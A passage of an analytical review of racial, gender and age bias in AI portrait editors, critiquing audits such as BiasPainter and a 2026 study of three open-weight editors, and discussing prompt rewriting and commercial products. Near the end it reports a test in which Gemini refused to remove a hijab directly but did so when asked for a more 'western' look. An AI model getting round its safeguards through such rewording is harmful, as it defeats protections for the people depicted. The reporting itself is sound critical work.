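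The annotators also judged only whether a face had changed, not whether the prompt had caused the change. The figure therefore describes the accuracy of the measurements, although Wang and colleagues present it as accuracy in detecting bias. They write that 100% of their test cases triggered social bias. That can't mean every edit noticeably changed the person, because unchanged pairs made up half of the accuracy check.

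### Asking the generator to keep the person the same

Wang and colleagues then tried a simple remedy. For each generator in the main paper, they chose six high-scoring professions, one for each direction of change in gender, age and skin brightness. They added an instruction that the output "maintains the same gender/race/age as the input image" and regenerated the images.

| Generator | Average size of score, original prompt | With the added instruction |
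|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Midjourney | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 1.08 | 0.85 |

The average scores fell in every generator, but some individual scores did not. The gender score for "nurse" stayed at 1.00 in Stable Diffusion 2.1, and "bartender" darkened faces more than before in InstructPix2Pix, where its score went from −2.18 to −2.71.

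Part of the improvement may be due to chance. Wang and colleagues tested words with extreme scores, and such scores are usually extreme partly by chance. If real differences between words were about as large as the chance errors, a score of 1.0 would typically fall to about 0.5 on a second run, even without a new instruction. A fair test would rerun the original prompt alongside the new one and compare the two results.

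The gender scores in this test also have oddities. Two of the new scores, 0.94 and 0.39, correspond to eighteenths rather than ninths, so the scores before and after may come from different numbers of pictures. All five professions that had made women look like men also have positive scores afterwards. For "pilot" in Midjourney, the score goes from −1.0 to +1.0. Taken literally, this means that telling Midjourney to preserve gender made it turn men into women. A lost minus sign seems more likely, in which case the instruction had no effect on pilots.

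It is also unclear how the instruction could have worked in Stable Diffusion. Its text encoder receives only the prompt, so it has no way to determine which gender "the same gender as the input image" refers to. The extra words may simply have weakened the influence of the job title. InstructPix2Pix receives the portrait as a separate input, so it had a better chance of following the instruction, but its average fell by only about a fifth.

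## The 2026 audit of three portrait editors

Most of the systems in the BiasPainter audit were general image generators from 2022 and 2023. Seo and colleagues applied the same basic method, comparing each output with its source portrait, to three recent systems that can edit photographs: FLUX.2-dev, Step1X-Edit-v1p2 and Qwen-Image-Edit-2511. All three are open-weight models that receive the portrait without added noise. Each model edited 84 portraits with 20 prompts, for a total of 5,040 edited pictures.

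### Portraits, prompts and scores

The portraits come from FairFace, the photo collection used to train the classifier of the same name. The researchers chose one portrait for every combination of seven races, two genders and six age groups, from the twenties to over 70, so each racial group contains 12 people. They picked sharp, evenly lit, front-facing photographs with neutral expressions. Each editor made 240 edits per racial group.

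Ten prompts describe occupations: a senior executive, military strategist, medical specialist, airport security supervisor, politician, kindergarten teacher, housekeeper, cleaner, athlete and fashion model. The other ten concern vulnerability, including disability, ageing and dependence on free meals. None of the prompts mentions race or skin colour, but they specify more than a role. The executive prompt, for example, includes "formal business attire, confident posture, and a composed facial expression".

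One prompt places the person in an area reserved for pregnant people and hints at "a life stage requiring additional care". Half of the portraits show men, and an editor that made one of them look like a woman under that prompt may have been following the instruction.

Two judge models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, compared each output with its source and scored it from 1 to 5 on five scales. From these scores, Seo and colleagues define two failures:

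- *Soft erasure* means that the editor returns a picture but leaves out the requested edit, or barely makes it. An edit-success score of 1 or 2 counts.
- *Stereotype replacement* means that the edit changes the person's apparent race or gender without being asked to. A score of 3 or more on either scale counts, where 1 means no change and 5 means a complete change.

A 3 on the race scale means an "ambiguous" change in some features, so a flagged person may not look like a member of another group. The threshold also applies regardless of the direction of the change, so a White executive who looked Black after the edit would count as stereotype replacement, even though that contradicts the usual stereotype.

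On the skin-tone scale, by contrast, 3 means no change, 4 means slightly lighter and 5 means much lighter, and any score above 3 counts as lightening.

When the two judges differ by no more than one point, the audit averages their scores and rounds halves up. Skin tone scores of 3 and 4 therefore become 4, which counts as lightening, while scores of 2 and 3 become 3, which counts as no change. If nobody's skin changed, but one judge wrongly reported slight lightening in 10% of pictures and slight darkening in another 10%, the audit would record lightening in 10% and darkening in none. This rule probably inflates the overall lightening rate, though it would not create a gap between racial groups unless the judges disagreed more often about some groups than others.

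### What the judge models found

Each editor lightened the person's skin in 62% to 71% of its outputs. The rate was 72–75% for Indian and Black portraits, 54% for East Asian ones and 44% for White ones. The average skin-tone scores were only 3.51 to 3.70, so most of the changes were probably small.

Changes in apparent race were much less common:

| Race-change score of 3 or more | Step1X-Edit | Qwen-Image-Edit | FLUX.2 |
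|---|---|---|---|
| All portraits | 8.0% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| White | 2.1% | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| East Asian | 6.2% | 7.3% | 9.6% |
| Southeast Asian | 7.8% | 8.9% | 15.1% |
| Latino | 8.4% | 9.1% | 15.1% |
| Black | 8.9% | 9.7% | 16.7% |
| Middle Eastern | 9.1% | 10.4% | 17.9% |
| Indian | 10.2% | 11.8% | 18.5% |

The groups rank in almost the same order in all three editors, and White portraits are always the least affected. Some of the figures are slightly inconsistent, but not by enough to affect the main pattern. The headline rate for White portraits is 1%, but the three White figures in the table average 2.2%. For Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit, the group rates average about half a percentage point less than the overall rates, even though every group has the same number of portraits.

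Step1X-Edit changed apparent race the least, but it also failed to make the requested edit in 21.6% of cases, compared with 6.2% for FLUX.2 and 3.0% for Qwen-Image-Edit. An editor that returns a portrait almost untouched is unlikely to change the person's apparent race. If none of Step1X-Edit's failed edits changed apparent race, its rate among the remaining edits was about 10%, slightly higher than Qwen-Image-Edit's rate calculated the same way. An audit that compares editors should therefore also report how often apparent race changes among successful edits.

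The soft-erasure rates are uncertain because several vulnerability prompts call for subtle edits. In one, a need for medical care should be "implied through subtle visual cues rather than overt medical equipment". An editor that followed this prompt closely might produce a picture that a judge scores as barely edited.

The age scores averaged 2.89 to 3.00, where 3 means the person looks within five years of their age in the source. But one of the 20 prompts asks for the person as they might look 30 years later. If the editors carried out that edit fully and scored 5 each time, the other 19 prompts averaged only about 2.8 to 2.9. The ageing prompt would then have hidden a slight tendency to make people look younger.

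With 12 people per racial group, the size of each gap is also uncertain. If edits of the same face had a correlation of 0.5, as in the earlier examples, the 95% interval for the 30-point gap in lightening between White portraits and Indian and Black portraits would run from about 6 to 53 points. A racial difference would remain likely, but it could be small or very large. The audit also has only one portrait for each combination of race, gender and age, which is too few to draw conclusions about a group such as Indian women in their fifties.

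### What people saw in the same pictures

To check the judge models, Seo and colleagues asked 30 people to rate 1,000 pictures, with three people rating each one. Half the pictures came from the main audit, and the other half were new versions made with a more detailed prompt meant to preserve the person's appearance.

The ratings of the 500 original pictures also showed racial differences in skin-tone change. Chance alone would produce differences that large less than one time in 1,000, and a gap as large as the one between White portraits and all the others about one time in 50. These tests treat each picture as independent, but the 500 pictures came from only 84 portraits, so the evidence is weaker than it appears.

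People saw much less lightening than the judge models did:

| Average skin-tone score (3 means no change) | Judge models | People |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 | 3.64 | 3.22 |
| Step1X-Edit | 3.46 | 3.18 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 3.59 | 3.19 |

Human raters saw an average shift of about 0.2 points, compared with 0.56 for the judges. The headline figure of 62–71% comes from the judges, and a count based on the human ratings could be much lower. But careless answers would pull the human average towards the middle of the scale, which here means no change. On some scales the raters' agreement was only slightly better than chance, so some of them probably answered carelessly or found the task difficult.

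There is also some doubt about which question the raters answered. An earlier version of the paper gives it as "Did the skin tone change unintentionally?", with answers from 1 for no to 5 for a significant change. On that scale, an average of 3.2 would mean a moderate change, either lighter or darker, and would not be comparable with the judges' scores. The same version states that the questions matched the judges' scales exactly, and the averages are so close to 3 that the raters probably did treat 3 as no change. The wording still matters a lot, because the raters' scores are meant to confirm that skin became lighter.

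Neither the judge models nor the people worked blind. The models' instructions included the source portrait's race, gender and estimated age, along with the edit prompt. A model given "Race=Black" may be more likely to report lighter skin than one given "Race=White", which could exaggerate the gap between those groups. Latino faces are also hard to label from a photograph, so a model told that the source is Latino could mark an unchanged face as altered because it doesn't match the label.

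The human raters also saw demographic information about the source. According to the audit's project page, *Evaluating Demographic Misrepresentation in Image-to-Image Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026), they saw the original edit and the version with the more detailed prompt side by side. Because the raters had much the same cues as the judges, their agreement doesn't rule out an effect of the labels. Rerunning the judges without the labels, or with the wrong ones on a sample of pairs, would be an easy way to measure that effect.

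Of the 30 raters, 17 were White, 8 were Black and one was Asian, although three of the seven groups in the portraits were Asian (East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian). Seo and colleagues note that people from different cultures may perceive race and skin tone differently, and that the study's categories reflect a Western view.

### Drift or stereotype

Seo and colleagues report skin lightening in every category of prompt, including positions of authority, cleaning, pregnancy and disability. If a stereotype about status and skin colour were the cause, the executive prompt should instead lighten skin more than the cleaner prompt. No common stereotype links wheelchairs or free meals with pale skin. General drift explains lightening across so many categories at least as well as occupational stereotypes do.

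The choice of prompt could still have an effect on top of the drift. Researchers could check for this with the audit's existing pictures, because each editor applied both prompts to the same 84 people with the same seed. They would subtract each person's change as a cleaner from their change as an executive. The result would still include differences in clothing and lighting, since the two prompts ask for different styles.

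The audit has no control edit, so we can't tell how much of the lightening would have happened with an innocuous request. Other research makes it plausible that some would have. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do DiT Editors Drift?*, gave several editors prompts that asked for no change and fed each output back in for ten rounds. The editors included FLUX.2 Klein and Qwen Image 2.0, close relatives of two of the audited editors. The pictures moved steadily away from the originals, including in overall colour and tone.

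In FLUX.2, the researchers also skipped the compression and decompression between rounds. This preserved more fine detail but did less to stop the shift in colour and tone, so most of that shift seems to come from the diffusion network. Their 120 test images showed creatures, buildings and scenery, and they did not measure skin tone. Ten rounds magnify a change that might be hard to see after one.

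Drift can also affect some groups more than others, as with the hair edits described earlier. In mixed sequences of hair, accessory and pose edits, Nair and colleagues found that all six editors they tested made the most extra changes to dark-skinned men. Qwen-Edit made 52 extra changes per 100 instructions for dark-skinned men and 32 for light-skinned men, the next most affected group. But the same editor left light-skinned women the least recognisable in three of the four types of edit. The most affected group can therefore depend on what the auditor measures, and neither measure covers changes in skin tone or apparent race.

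The audit also used only one seed per editor, and that seed could have brightened every picture the editor made. FLUX.2 and Step1X-Edit ran with seed 42, and Qwen-Image-Edit with seed 0. The agreement between editors is somewhat reassuring, since the same seed doesn't have the same effect in differently built models. But if each seed were equally likely to brighten or darken, all three would brighten one time in eight.

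The lower figure for White portraits is also hard to interpret because pale skin has less room to get lighter. Even if an editor brightened every picture equally, the judges might notice the change less on a pale face. The East Asian figure of 54% fits this explanation, since the skin tones of East Asian and White people in FairFace largely overlap.

Room to lighten explains the other groups' rates less well. Because all seven groups are the same size, the overall rates imply that the rates for Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino portraits averaged between 70% and 77%. Black and Indian portraits had about the same rate, although Latino and Middle Eastern people often have much lighter skin than Black people. If only the room to lighten mattered, Black portraits should have a clearly higher rate. Comparing how far each portrait's skin tone moved, and not just how often, would be more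 informative.

The race-change scores are better evidence that the editors favour White faces. An editor that pulled every face towards an average of all seven groups would also change White faces, yet White faces changed race in only 1–3% of edits. But the scale doesn't record which group a face moved towards. The editors might reproduce White faces more accurately, perhaps because their training data included more of them, and make other faces less specific without making them look White.

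In an earlier version of the paper, Seo and colleagues wrote that the lightening suggested "deeply embedded priors in diffusion-based architectures". In the latest version they describe it as a pattern in the outputs and decline to name a cause. Their evidence supports this later description better, but an appendix on the prompts still attributes any shift to the model's prior associations. They present the results as a diagnosis of how three open-weight editors handle these portraits, not as an estimate of how often users encounter such changes. Closed commercial editors, other prompts and a wider range of faces could all give different rates.

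### A gender test with pronouns in the prompts

A separate experiment tested stereotypes about gender and work. FLUX.2 followed the stereotype in 84% of cases and Qwen-Image-Edit in 86%, where 50% would mean no bias.

The 50 prompts come from WinoBias, a set of sentences written to test whether language software matches pronouns to jobs according to stereotypes. Each sentence involves two people, as in "The CEO liked the hairdresser because he liked the hairstyles provided." The researchers supplied portraits of a man and a woman. For half of the prompts, they counted a picture as following the stereotype if a person in a job such as CEO looked male, and for the other half if a person in a job such as nurse looked female.

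About 40 of the 50 sentences contain "he", "his", "she" or "her", and the pronoun always matches the stereotype. In the example, "he" refers to the CEO, so an editor that draws a male CEO has followed the prompt correctly. An editor with no gender stereotypes that followed every pronoun and chose at random for the other ten sentences would score about 90%, higher than either real editor. The experiment therefore can't show that the job titles had any effect.

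A second possible problem is that the editors seem to have received both portraits at once. Seo and colleagues left out Step1X-Edit because it can't take paired portraits as input. An editor given both could make the man the CEO and the woman the hairdresser without changing anyone's gender, and the picture would still count as stereotyped. To test for prompt effects, an auditor would give the editor one portrait at a time and a prompt with no pronoun. Running each sentence again with the pronouns swapped would show how much the editors rely on them.

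The main audit is a better test because its prompts have no gendered pronouns. Its gender-change scores averaged 1.41 for FLUX.2, 1.28 for Step1X-Edit and 1.20 for Qwen-Image-Edit. The lowest possible score is 1 and an edit is flagged as a gender change only at 3 or above, so these averages mean that at most 21%, 14% and 10% of edits, respectively, were flagged.

Nair and colleagues cite the audit as showing that models often turn a woman into a man when the prompt asks for a senior executive. The averages neither confirm nor rule this out, because they combine 20 prompts and both genders. The executive prompt accounts for only 42 edits of women per editor, so a high rate of such changes would barely affect the overall average.

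### Describing the face in the prompt

The researchers also tried a remedy that needs no retraining. They used Gemini 3 Flash to describe seven visible features of the source portrait: skin tone, facial structure, eyes, nose, lips, hair and anything distinctive, such as glasses or wrinkles. They then put a short version of this description before the edit prompt. For one Black woman in her thirties, it began "Maintain the person's deep brown skin with warm undertones", followed by her face shape, nose, lips and braids.

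The descriptions deliberately leave out racial labels, which might bring in the editor's own associations. In the terms of the Bayesian example, "deep brown skin" moves the prompt's prior towards the person in the photograph. It should help most when the prior would otherwise favour somebody else, and the reported results for FLUX.2 follow that pattern:

| Source portrait | Fall in average race-change score |
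|---|---|
| Black | 1.48 |
| Indian | 1.23 |
| Latino | 1.08 |
| Southeast Asian | 0.88 |
| Middle Eastern | 0.79 |
| East Asian | 0.56 |
| White | 0.06 |

These numbers can't all be right. FLUX.2's race-change score averaged 1.62 before the remedy, both in the full audit and in the sample of 500 pictures. The lowest possible score is 1, so the average could fall by at most 0.62, but the falls in the table average 0.87.

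The fall of 1.48 for Black portraits is implausible even on its own. The lowest possible score is 1, so their average must have started at 2.48 or higher, yet only 16.7% of their edits scored 3 or more. An average that high would require nearly all of those edits to score 5 and nearly all the others to score 2, and the remedy would then have to bring almost every score down to 1.

One possible explanation is that the table covers only pictures in which the race had already changed. In the earlier version of the paper, the researchers say they reran "cases with observed drift", but the latest version describes a sample that preserves the proportions of the full audit. Choosing high-scoring cases would make the falls arithmetically possible but would also exaggerate the benefit, because very high scores tend to fall on any second run.

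The human ratings give a more believable estimate. Across the three editors, the description lowered raters' race-change scores by an average of 0.14 points, from about 1.45, which removed roughly a third of the change they saw. Scores also fell by 0.17 for gender and 0.12 for skin tone.

The remedy also lowered people's edit-success scores by 0.43 points on average. Seo and colleagues attribute this to the extra constraints, which limit how much the editor can change the person's appearance. Some of the improvement in the race and gender results may therefore come from weaker edits. An auditor could check this by comparing only pairs of pictures in which the edit succeeded equally well with and without the remedy. To test whether the detailed description matters, the auditor could replace it with a sentence of similar length that only asks the editor to keep the person's appearance.

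Seo and colleagues argue that developers should be responsible for preserving a person's appearance, because otherwise the people whose faces change most have to do the most work to prevent it. A vision-language model can write the description for them, but its mistakes become part of the prompt. If it describes medium-brown skin as "light olive", the user has unknowingly asked for lighter skin.

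## Prompt rewriting and user trials in commercial products

In a commercial product, a language model may rewrite the user's prompt before it reaches the image model, so a change in someone's face can come from words the user never typed. Anyone who runs an open-weight editor can choose the exact words it receives.

### What rewriting adds to a prompt

As of November 2026, OpenAI tells developers that when they use its image generation tool, the chat model automatically revises their prompt "for improved performance". In OpenAI's example, the original prompt describes a cat hugging an otter "with an orange scarf". The revision usefully specifies that the otter is wearing the scarf, but it also adds details that were not in the original, making both animals "cute and friendly" and specifying a "warm, heartwarming style".

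Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* describes how its Azure cloud service rewrote prompts for OpenAI's DALL·E 3. In one example, the service expanded a six-word request for a watercolour of the Seattle skyline to 86 words, adding a setting sun and a snow-covered Mount Rainier. Customers couldn't turn the rewriting off, and the same prompt could come out differently each time. Microsoft retired the model on 4 March 2026.

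Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rewriter adds the word "youthful" to 30% of "executive" edits and 5% of control edits. With that word, 60% of people look younger in the output, and without it 10% do. The "executive" edits would then make 25% of people look younger, compared with 12.5% for the control edits. The rewriter would cause the whole gap, even if the image model had no association between executives and youth.

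This is still a prompt effect, and knowing where it arose doesn't help the user. But the developer could remove it by changing the rewriter's instructions, without retraining the image model. An auditor who had saved the rewritten prompts could find the cause by comparing only the edits whose rewritten prompts didn't include "youthful", where the rate would be 10% for both.

OpenAI returns the rewritten text to developers in a field named `revised_prompt`. An auditor should save it for every edit, including the controls, because an edit such as "change the background to a grey wall" no longer works as a control if the rewriter adds flattering light. Rewriting also adds randomness, so two runs of the same request may differ because of the starting noise, the rewritten wording or both.

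OpenAI's tool can also either edit a picture already in the conversation or generate a new one, and by default the model selects one automatically. An auditor should set it to edit, because a new picture is less likely to resemble the person.

Automatic prompt rewriting seems most likely to do harm when the user wants a particular result. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) cites a study in which 1,891 people tried to reproduce target images with DALL·E 2 or DALL·E 3. Rewriting cut DALL·E 3's advantage over DALL·E 2 by 58%. The study didn't measure changes to faces, but someone who uploads a portrait also has a target image in mind.

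### Hidden instructions about diversity

Some developers have deliberately changed the people in their pictures. In July 2022, OpenAI announced a technique in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* for prompts that describe a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". In its internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique. BiasPainter used prompts of this kind, so if the technique also applied to edits, it may have influenced BiasPainter's DALL·E 2 results.

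Later instructions were more specific. Popular AI describes a set that Derek Leben extracted from GPT-4 in December 2023. These instructions required the model to specify each person's gender and ancestry in its image descriptions, and to choose among ancestries with "EQUAL probability". Leben and Vincent Conitzer reported that the rule was gone the following month.

Google had a similar aim, but paused Gemini's generation of images of people in February 2024. It explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people without accounting for cases where a range was inappropriate.

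All of this concerned images generated from text that didn't specify the person's race. In a portrait edit, the photograph already shows the person's race, so the same instruction would change it without the user asking. The results would probably differ from those of a learned stereotype, because a rule that gives every ancestry equal odds would change people's apparent race to many different groups, while a generator's prior tends to shift it towards one or two.

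These past instructions don't show that today's products contain anything similar. The GPT-4 rule disappeared within a month, so an audit of a product should give the date of every run.

### Redrawing a photograph from a description

A product can also replace the user's photograph with a written description. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the model took a text prompt as its input, and OpenAI built it into ChatGPT. The chat model would therefore presumably have to describe a user's photograph in words, and DALL·E 3 would draw somebody who matched the description.

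"A woman in her twenties with long dark hair and a grey sweatshirt" fits millions of people. The description gives no evidence about anything it omits (odds of 1 to 1 in the Bayesian example), so those details depend on the prior. In OpenAI's tests of prompts such as "a doctor", 90% of the people DALL·E 3 drew looked White and 7% looked East Asian. If a description of an East Asian woman neither stated nor hinted at her race, the woman in the picture would look East Asian about 7% of the time. Adding "East Asian" would correct her apparent race, but the picture would still show a different woman.

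OpenAI moved away from this arrangement in March 2025 with an image generator that takes pictures as inputs and transforms them, described in its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025). Other products could still work from descriptions. To check, an auditor could photograph someone in front of a wall with an irregular pattern of dots and ask the product to edit the picture. If the exact pattern survives, the image model must have received the photograph. If the pattern is lost, the result is inconclusive, because a model that received the photograph may also redraw the wall.

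### Portrait AI

Portrait AI, an app launched around February 2020, redrew photographs in the style of 18th-century European paintings. Around May 2020, three years before Rona Wang's headshot, users began to complain on Twitter that it made people of colour look White (Li, Kingsley and colleagues, 2023, *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*).

The app's maker, apparently a single developer, added a note apologising that the AI had been "trained mostly on portraits of people of European ethnicity" and promising to fix this soon. The problem remained when Li and colleagues wrote their paper. By then, people had installed the Android version more than a million times.

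The app originally applied one style to everyone, so differences between prompts can't explain the changes, which were general drift. The maker's explanation fits a generator that fills in lost details from faces common in its training data. An 18th-century style suggests a European sitter but doesn't require one.

Li and colleagues collected 1,440 relevant tweets over 20 months. The tweets can't show how often the app changed someone's apparent race, because those it had happened to had more reason to complain. Most users who posted their portraits barely mentioned bias, perhaps because the app hadn't changed their apparent race or because they didn't mind.

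### Luu's reruns of the LinkedIn prompt

Luu responded more directly to the argument that Wang's picture was a single chance result. In a post from about 2024, he describes running her prompt in Playground AI on photographs of himself, with "man" in place of "girl". Luu is of Vietnamese descent and writes that his features look distinctively Vietnamese.

| Source portrait | Outputs shown | How they looked |
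|---|---|---|
| Light-skinned winter photograph | 8 | 3 very European, 1 ambiguous, 4 described only as neither East nor Southeast Asian |
| Tanned summer photograph | 4 | 3 South Asian, 1 Black |

He evidently made more pictures than he shows, since he writes that the tool "usually" made the person in the winter photograph look White and occasionally made the person in the summer one look Chinese, but never Vietnamese.

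The tool seems to have roughly kept the man's skin tone but lost his finer features, then filled them in from a group it often draws with that skin tone. This would explain why the tanned photograph did not come back White, as it should have if the prompt simply made everyone White. On this reading, the tool pulls faces towards common categories. A Vietnamese man loses his likeness either way, and whether he ends up looking White or South Asian may depend on how tanned he is in the original photograph.

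The evidence for this is thin. None of the 12 displayed outputs clearly looks Southeast Asian, but the true rate of such outputs could still be as high as 26%, even if all 12 were independent runs. Luu judged the pictures himself, knowing what he was looking for. The two photographs may also differ in lighting and pose, and a South Asian face in the output could still have lighter skin than the tanned face in the source photograph.

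He also had no control edit, so the changes could be general drift and owe nothing to the words "professional linkedin profile photo".

Another set of pictures in Luu's post is weak evidence that the wording had some influence. Rob Ricci asked for LinkedIn profile pictures of professors in various fields. Among 28 pictures from seven fields, including nursing and gender studies, only one or two people didn't look White. A prior that skewed could easily outweigh what remained of a face the tool had only partly preserved. But Ricci's set doesn't include people who weren't professors on LinkedIn, so the tool may have drawn nearly everyone as White by default.

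One defence of the tool on Reddit was that popular Stable Diffusion models draw Asian women very often, so image generators can't be biased against them. Luu found that the site in question was full of smutty pictures, and he does not accept that these make up for turning an Asian woman White in a headshot. A generator's prior depends on the prompt, so it can draw too many Asian women for one request and still turn an Asian woman White in another.

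The other defence was that White faces are the most common in America. Luu compares this to a garage whose booking system turns a request for winter tyres into an oil change because oil changes are the most common appointment, which customers would call a bug.

### Visible differences and smoother skin

More recent trials concern other aspects of a person's appearance. Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026) reports that BBC Wales gave five AI tools photographs of people with visible differences, such as scars, birthmarks and skin conditions, with the instruction "make this person normal".

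In the first test, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok removed the differences and left clothes and hair unchanged, while Claude and Meta AI refused. With a second photograph, ChatGPT and Grok complied again, but Gemini also refused. SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026), describing a different test, points out that Claude can't edit images, so its refusal is not evidence about image editing.

The tools treated "normal" as "without a visible difference", which many people would find offensive. But the prompt was a request to change the person, and removing a scar is a plausible way to follow it. The BBC tests are therefore weak evidence of unrequested changes and no evidence about apparent race.

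Rhiannon Morgan, who has a rare skin condition, found that a photograph in her workplace newsletter showed her with smooth skin and no redness. According to Tech Times UK, the AI's task was to rearrange images, not to change anyone's appearance. The design company Canva said that it does not automatically retouch photos and was investigating, so the cause is unconfirmed.

In *I Asked AI to Add a Dog to My Photo*, Smith (2026) describes an edit that also whitened Smith's teeth and smoothed Smith's skin. Adding a dog is a nearly ideal control edit because it has no obvious connection with a person's teeth. If such changes happened regularly, they would be general drift, of the kind that a reward model that scores attractive faces higher could produce. Smoother skin can also make someone look younger, so an audit of apparent age might detect it.

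SmarterArticles describes an October 2026 Guardian test of Gemini that used an AI-generated picture of a woman in a hijab. Gemini refused a direct request to remove the hijab, but showed her with uncovered hair when the reporter asked for a more "western" look. The safeguard evidently caught the explicit request but missed the same change when it came from an association with the word "western". A safeguard against requests to change someone's race could have the same gap, because a request for a professional headshot could change the person's apparent race without mentioning race.

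### What OpenAI publishes about its image tools

OpenAI has published demographic results for pictures generated from text. In the March 2025 addendum, OpenAI compared the new GPT-4o generator with DALL·E 3 on prompts for one person:

| Measure | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| People who looked male | 86% | 79% |
| People who looked White | 90% | 67% |
| People with light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Prompts that gave more than one gender in 20 runs | 35% | 46% |
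| Prompts that gave more than one race in 20 runs | 52% | 85% |

GPT-4o drew more varied pictures, but for 54% of the prompts it still drew the same gender all 20 times. The addendum has no equivalent results for uploaded photographs, although editing them was one of the main new features.

OpenAI's safeguards for children could make editing fail more often for some adults than for others. At launch, OpenAI blocked edits of realistic photographs of children and set its classifier to label borderline cases as children. The classifier recognised only 78% of realistic adults as adults, and OpenAI warned that it might label younger-looking adults as children. An audit that ignored refusals could therefore leave out many of its youngest-looking adults.

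OpenAI's later system cards, *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026), focus on how often safeguards stop violent, sexual and other prohibited images. Neither reports demographic bias or how well edits preserve the appearance of people in different groups. For Images 2.5, OpenAI compared model versions on the same prompts using McNemar's test, which would also work for portraits.

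OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) says that subjects look "more recognizable" and that the model is better at editing only what the user asked for, but it gives no figures by group. The average can improve even if results get worse for one group. For example, if four-fifths of users were light-skinned, and the share of faces an editor preserved rose from 90% to 96% for them but fell from 85% to 80% for dark-skinned users, the overall rate would rise from 89% to about 93%.

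Outside tests fill little of this gap. PhotoWorkout's *We Ran OpenAI’s New Image Model on Real Photos* praises how Images 2.5 relit a portrait and kept the composition of its test photographs, but warns that the model regenerates the whole frame, which means a face can drift. A reviewer's impression of a few photographs can't show whether faces drift more for some people than for others. For Gemini, Nair and colleagues provide more informative evidence, having counted extra changes in dark-skinned men, but those changes concern hair and beards, and the version tested was the older Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

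OpenAI now has a newer model, which has its own system card. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (4 November 2026) reports that the company's image tools produce 4 billion pictures a week. If one in 100 of those were a portrait edit, and one in 100 of those edits changed the person's apparent race, that would be 400,000 such changes a week.
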